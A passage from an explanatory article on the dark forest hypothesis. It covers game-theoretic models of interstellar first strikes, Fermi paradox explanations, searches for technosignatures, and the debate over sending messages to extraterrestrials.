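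Korhonen makes a rough estimate of this risk. To escape punishment, an attacker must identify all the essential targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no witness able and willing to respond. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all four hold is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81.5 per cent, which leaves an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment. At 90 per cent, the chance of punishment is 34 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 99.75 per cent confidence in each condition.

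A few survivors would be enough to undo a first strike. Korhonen says that five thousand people, growing at 1 per cent a year, could reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still a short time for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

An attacker could try to hide its origin by firing from a ship far outside its home system. In *Death's End*, Singer cannot tell who destroyed Trisolaris, but nobody knows how easy a real interstellar weapon would be to trace. In Ou's second simulation, giving each strike a 60 per cent chance of exposing the attacker cut the share of discoveries that led to a first strike from 36 to 14 per cent.

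In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that the likely existence of many undetected civilizations is a reason for trust. If humanity found one civilization nearby, they reason, there would probably be many more that it had not found, and something must be preventing them all from attacking. Two civilizations that both reasoned this way would expect restraint from each other and escape the Hobbesian trap. However, Jebari and Asker leave open what prevents the attacks, and the explanation might be that civilizations hide. Hiding would let many civilizations survive side by side, but it would not protect two that had already found each other.

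The presence of many civilizations can also make each one reluctant to strike without making the target much safer. Navarro and Pereau model this as a volunteer's dilemma. Everyone gains v if somebody destroys a newly located civilization, but only the striker loses c, so each would rather another did it. If c is a tenth of v and a hundred civilizations have found the target, each strikes with a probability of about 2.3 per cent in equilibrium. The chance that at least one strikes is still about 90 per cent. A broadcast like Luo Ji's could therefore be deadly even if nearly all who heard it chose not to strike.

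### An incomplete list of players

Dam examined sixteen treatments of first strikes, ten of which assume that the players know exactly who is in the game. Dam drops that assumption and works out how far the case for striking, or for any other course of action, still holds.

Dam's main example strongly favours striking because the neighbour is certain to keep attacking. In each time step, the civilization survives with probability 0.9 if it is not attacked. Each of the neighbour's attacks kills it with probability 0.99, and its own strike succeeds with probability 0.9. Over the present step and the next two, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If nobody else is there, striking is better by a margin m of about 0.72 steps.

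An unknown civilization could reverse this. It might destroy the aggressor anyway, then help a civilization that had held fire or attack one that had struck. Over n later steps, such interference could put doing nothing ahead by almost a(n − 1) steps, where a is the chance of surviving a step without attacks. If w is the chance that an unknown civilization acts, striking is certain to be the better bet only while (1 − w)m is at least as large as wa(n − 1). That makes the highest safe value of w

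m / (m + a(n − 1)).

In the example, the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. Dam proves that m is always smaller than a(n − 1), so the threshold is always below one half. It falls to 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred. Below the threshold, striking is the better choice in expectation whatever else the civilization believes about the others. Above it, striking may still be better, but the case for it must assume something about what the unknown civilizations would do, unless the civilization knows that every other course would destroy it.

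The threshold falls steeply over long periods because unknown civilizations might help very effectively. If they might attack but would never help, all three thresholds are about 0.47. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the nearest unknown civilization is so far away that it needs five steps to respond instead of one, though nobody can be certain that it is.

Dam recommends neither striking nor restraint, and neither is safer in every case. A strike can make a civilization safer even though it reveals the civilization's position. In another of Dam's examples, a powerful hunter that can attack only once has already found a civilization. If the civilization strikes a harmless neighbour, it reveals itself to a second, much weaker hunter, which attacks it before the powerful hunter does. The powerful hunter then thinks its target may already have been destroyed and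 uses its attack elsewhere. On average, the civilization is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

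## The dark forest in the debates over searching for aliens and messaging them

The idea that aliens might attack anyone who makes too much radio noise is older than Liu's novel. In 1983 David Brin, a scientist and science fiction writer, reviewed the possible explanations for what he called the Great Silence, including "deadly probes". In *Xenology*, an essay for general readers, he describes a paranoid civilization that sends out machines that copy themselves until they fill the galaxy. When the machines detect radio traffic from a new civilization, they home in on it with bombs. Brin credits the idea partly to fiction, including Fred Saberhagen's stories about killer machines called Berserkers.

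In a passage that Science Frontiers reprinted in *The 'great silence'* (1984), Brin calls deadly probes one of only two explanations "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity". Non-exclusivity, as Ćirković (2009) explains in *Fermi's Paradox*, is a preference for explanations that need few independent causes. Nuclear war could explain a silent galaxy only if every civilization independently destroyed itself. But probes from a single civilization could silence all the others, and so could a single faulty machine that passed its fault on to its copies.

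Greg Bear used similar machines in his novel *The Forge of God* (1987). According to the Los Angeles Times review *Self-Reproducing Machines From Another Planet* (1987), they disguise their ships as rock formations and tell people contradictory stories. In Australia, robots claim to represent a peaceful galactic federation. At a second ship, in Death Valley, a creature says it stowed away after the ship destroyed its planet. One character compares humanity to foolish birds chirping in a tree and concludes that "the galactic skies are full of hawks".

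### Machines that spread and hunters that hide

Bear's hawks and Luo Ji's hunters should leave different evidence. The economist Robin Hanson asks why predatory probes would not also colonize the systems they visit, since that would give them more probes and deny resources to competitors. Colonization on that scale should visibly change planets, asteroids and stars, and Hanson sees no sign of this anywhere. Earth's survival also counts against the idea. If every system had a working probe, ours would have picked up the first radio stations within hours.

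Luo Ji's hunters can stay at home, keep quiet and fire from a distance, so an untouched solar system is no evidence against them. But the silence then seems to depend on many civilizations independently deciding to hide.

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, written in 2005, Kent (2011) offers a way around this. If predators tend to eliminate conspicuous species, the survivors will mostly be inconspicuous, whether they are prudent, lucky or just not interested in space. Kent also suggests that quiet species might attack a noisy neighbour because it may draw predators to the area, a motive Luo Ji doesn't mention.

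But Kent points out that attacking is risky too. When a conspicuous species suddenly goes silent, observers elsewhere can guess that an attacker is nearby and look for it. If that risk deters everyone from attacking, a species can broadcast safely, and nothing selects for silence any more. Kent therefore gives up the idea of a law without exceptions and proposes that some species attack anything they see, some watch for other predators first, and some never attack. Together, these species would make conspicuous ones much rarer, though Kent admits that this is not obviously the most likely outcome. In a comment published with the Kurzweil Library's *A Darwinian explanation for the Fermi paradox* (2011), Brin complained that the explanation had "been around a boringly long time".

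Reiss and Feng (2025) make a more recent argument, based on physics, in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*. They imagine a civilization living on ships that move so close to the speed of light that time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside. Its members could cross the galaxy within a lifetime. But while ten years passed on board, a rival would have 100,000 years to develop, so even slow progress would look to the travellers like a technological explosion. Their ships would also be fragile, because at that speed a one-gram pebble would strike with the energy of about 200 megatons of TNT. Reiss and Feng think these dangers would give such a civilization a strong motive to hide, though nobody knows whether any civilization lives this way.

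### Does it explain the silence?

The hardest requirement for any such explanation is that it must apply to nearly every civilization. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out that if 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 per cent would still leave most of the puzzle unexplained. They make the same objection to the idea that everyone is hiding.

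Hunters would have to be just as thorough. Suppose one new civilization in the galaxy becomes detectable every century, and hunters destroy 99 per cent of them within 200 years. At any moment, about two of the doomed civilizations are detectable. But one civilization escapes every 10,000 years, and if each survivor stays detectable for ten million years, there are a thousand detectable survivors. Hunters who hold back for fear of exposing themselves, as many did in Ou's simulations, would probably miss far more than 1 per cent.

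*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) narrows the choice to two explanations. Either technological civilizations have always been rare, or they are deliberately hiding from us, as in the "zoo hypothesis", which treats Earth as a kind of nature reserve. The paper objects to the zoo hypothesis because many different civilizations would have no reason to obey the same rule, and it calls the assumption that they would a "monocultural fallacy". The dark forest hypothesis is less open to this objection, because fear of destruction could lead very different civilizations to behave the same way. But it still requires hunters dangerous enough to frighten everyone, or efficient enough to remove those who aren't frightened.

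Sandberg and colleagues think the apparent absence of aliens may need no explanation. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilization stays detectable. People tend to put in a single best guess for each factor, as though they were certain of it. In a simplified example, Sandberg and colleagues use nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1, so the chance of a civilization at any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of its having none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.2, it still averages 0.1, but the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low factors make the product tiny.

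They then did the same with ranges meant to reflect real scientific uncertainty. The average number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, and there was a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which life originates, which they estimate with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A critic could say that such a wide spread builds in the answer, but the chance that we are alone was still about 30 per cent when they recombined other researchers' published guesses.

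Counting the silence as evidence raises the 52 per cent to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on which observations are included. Radio searches of nearby stars add only a few points. The 99.6 per cent figure comes from the apparent absence of any civilization that has settled the galaxy, but believers in the dark forest will object that frightened civilizations would not settle it visibly.

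Sandberg and colleagues' method can allow for that objection. Suppose we start with a 10 per cent probability that a dark forest, or something like it, would make every civilization undetectable. On their figures, the absence of settlement raises this to about 20 per cent, and the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is about 90 per cent instead of 99.6. In roughly half of that 20 per cent, the galaxy has no other civilizations to hide. The silence is therefore some evidence for the dark forest, but much less than Luo Ji supposes when he offers his theory as the solution to the paradox.

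### What a search could find

A civilization can switch off its transmitters, but its planet is harder to hide. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of alien technology, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) describe a band of sky from which observers can see Earth pass in front of the Sun. Astronomers in that band could have detected life on Earth billions of years ago, so hunters who destroyed every planet where they found life would have had plenty of time to destroy this one. Earth's survival is much weaker evidence against hunters who wait for signs of technology, because they have had only about a century to act.

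Vidal and colleagues also discuss a proposal for hiding a planet, in which a civilization would shine lasers at a distant observer to cancel the dip in starlight as the planet crosses its star. The observer might still detect the planet's gravity tugging on the star, and a tug without a dip could be a sign of cloaking. But most planets never cross their stars as seen from Earth, so astronomers would first need to know that the orbit was edge-on.

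Heat is a more general problem, because a civilization must eventually shed the energy it uses as heat. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found no civilization using more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. This result fits a universe of hidden civilizations and an empty one equally well, but it is harder to reconcile with Ye's axiom that civilizations keep expanding. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and at 1 per cent growth a year it would need the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years. A civilization that wants to stay hidden must stop growing long before that or find a way to conceal the heat of a whole star.

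The best positive evidence would be the strikes. Stars like the Sun are too light to explode as supernovae, so if several blew up or vanished, they would need an unusual explanation, especially if astronomers had detected signals from them. Kent notes that an attacker could make one victim's end look like self-destruction, but that this would be hard to believe if many species in one region seemed to destroy themselves at about the same time.

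Finding no strikes would prove little for now. The largest star catalogue, from the Gaia space telescope, lists about 1.8 billion stars. If astronomers watched all of them for ten years and saw no strike, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 17 in every 100 billion stars are struck each year.

A civilization that had broadcast openly for thousands of years would be better evidence against the hypothesis. One example would refute the claim that every located civilization is soon destroyed. Kent's version allows for a few lucky exceptions, so refuting it would take several such civilizations.

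### The dispute over sending messages

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has so far mostly meant listening. In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), Brin described five decades of SETI as fruitless. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals in the hope of a reply. Vidal and colleagues trace METI to a 1962 transmission to Venus and say there have been few transmissions since. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent the best-known one in 1974, toward a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away.

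According to Vidal and colleagues, no policy guides or limits these transmissions. Brin's *Shall We Shout Into the Cosmos?* lists a proposed, nonbinding protocol for deciding whether to send them. In practice, anyone who controls a powerful enough transmitter can decide for everybody. Vidal and colleagues consider this a fundamental objection to METI. The senders lack the consent of most of humanity and will die long before they could be held accountable for the consequences.

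Vidal and colleagues present the dark forest as a result in game theory. They write that if the danger of annihilation outweighs anything contact could offer, the equilibrium is to stay silent and immediately attack the source of any signal. This conclusion is too strong, since Ou's model justifies hiding much more easily than striking. Vidal and colleagues also cite Chao Yu's paper for the name "Dark Forest", though Yu recommended leaving a newly discovered civilization alone.

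The case for restraint requires only some chance that a listener is dangerous, whether or not that equilibrium holds. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) argue in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that any aliens we meet are probably much more advanced than we are, because humans have had radio for only about a century. We would almost certainly lose a fight with them. Kent adds that even a small probability of extinction may outweigh the possible gains, and suggests that a thoughtful species would watch for a long time before advertising itself. The physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar point in 2010 when he compared an alien visit to Columbus's arrival in America. In his 2011 comment, Brin hoped for a moratorium on "idiotic 'message' shouting till we learn a bit more". In 2015 a group of researchers called for a worldwide discussion before anyone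 sent more messages.

Supporters of METI reply that waiting may teach us nothing. If every civilization listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything, a problem that the Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev called the SETI paradox. Vidal and colleagues report a related argument by Douglas Vakoch, who later founded METI International. Aliens who already know about us may be waiting for us to make the first move, so sending a message is a way to test the zoo hypothesis.

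Small probabilities can also favour sending a message. Baum and colleagues point out that a superior civilization might help solve many of humanity's problems, and even a slight chance of help would be very valuable if one of those problems threatened extinction. They list more harmful outcomes than beneficial ones, but warn that this does not make harm more likely. Nobody has good grounds for choosing these tiny probabilities, so it is hard to settle the disagreement by multiplying them by enormous stakes. Restraint does have one clear advantage, because a message cannot be recalled once sent and people who wait can still send one later.

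Vidal suggests sending a large language model, which the recipients could question for years without waiting for another signal. This would remove the century-long delay between a question and its answer, which is one cause of the chain of suspicion. The recipients would still have reason to doubt the answers, because a hostile civilization could also send a friendly chatbot.

### Has Earth already given itself away?

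Some supporters of METI argue that silence is pointless because radio and television signals have been leaking into space for decades. Baum and colleagues calculated in 2011 that aliens within 100 light-years could receive the earliest radio broadcasts, and that those within 50 could watch television. These figures show how far the signals had travelled, but detecting them at that distance depends on the strength of the signal and the size of the receiver.

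A signal that spreads in all directions is a hundred times weaker at ten times the distance. A transmitter that focuses its power into a narrow beam can reach much further, but only in one direction. In older estimates collected by Sandberg and colleagues, humanity's ordinary radio emissions have a range of about 59 light-years, while special transmissions such as the Arecibo message have ranges from about 100 to 4,800 light-years.

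Leakage therefore weakens the case for restraint most for nearby stars. A message to a star 20 light-years away may tell its inhabitants little they could not already have learned, while one to a star 1,000 light-years away could reach listeners who would otherwise never have noticed us. But Vidal and colleagues note that signals from the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with its spacecraft, leak mostly along the plane in which the planets orbit, so some distant stars in that plane may receive far more than others. Aliens with better telescopes could also detect us from farther away. If they could already detect our cities or pollution, a message would tell them little except that we want to talk.

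### A message is not a curse

Luo Ji broadcast another star's position, but anyone who sends a real message draws the listener's attention to Earth. A hunter that receives the message may destroy the people who sent it before their experiment produces any other result.

In the novel, Luo Ji can also sleep until the result of his test is known, and only then does he make a threat that puts Earth at risk. Real senders have to accept the risk when they transmit. A reply from a star 50 light-years away would take at least a century to arrive, and a weapon slower than light would take longer. Even the 1962 transmission could so far have brought a response only from within 32 light-years. That region contains a few hundred stars, nearly all of them outside the beam, which was aimed at Venus. The lack of an attack since then is therefore almost no evidence that sending messages is safe.
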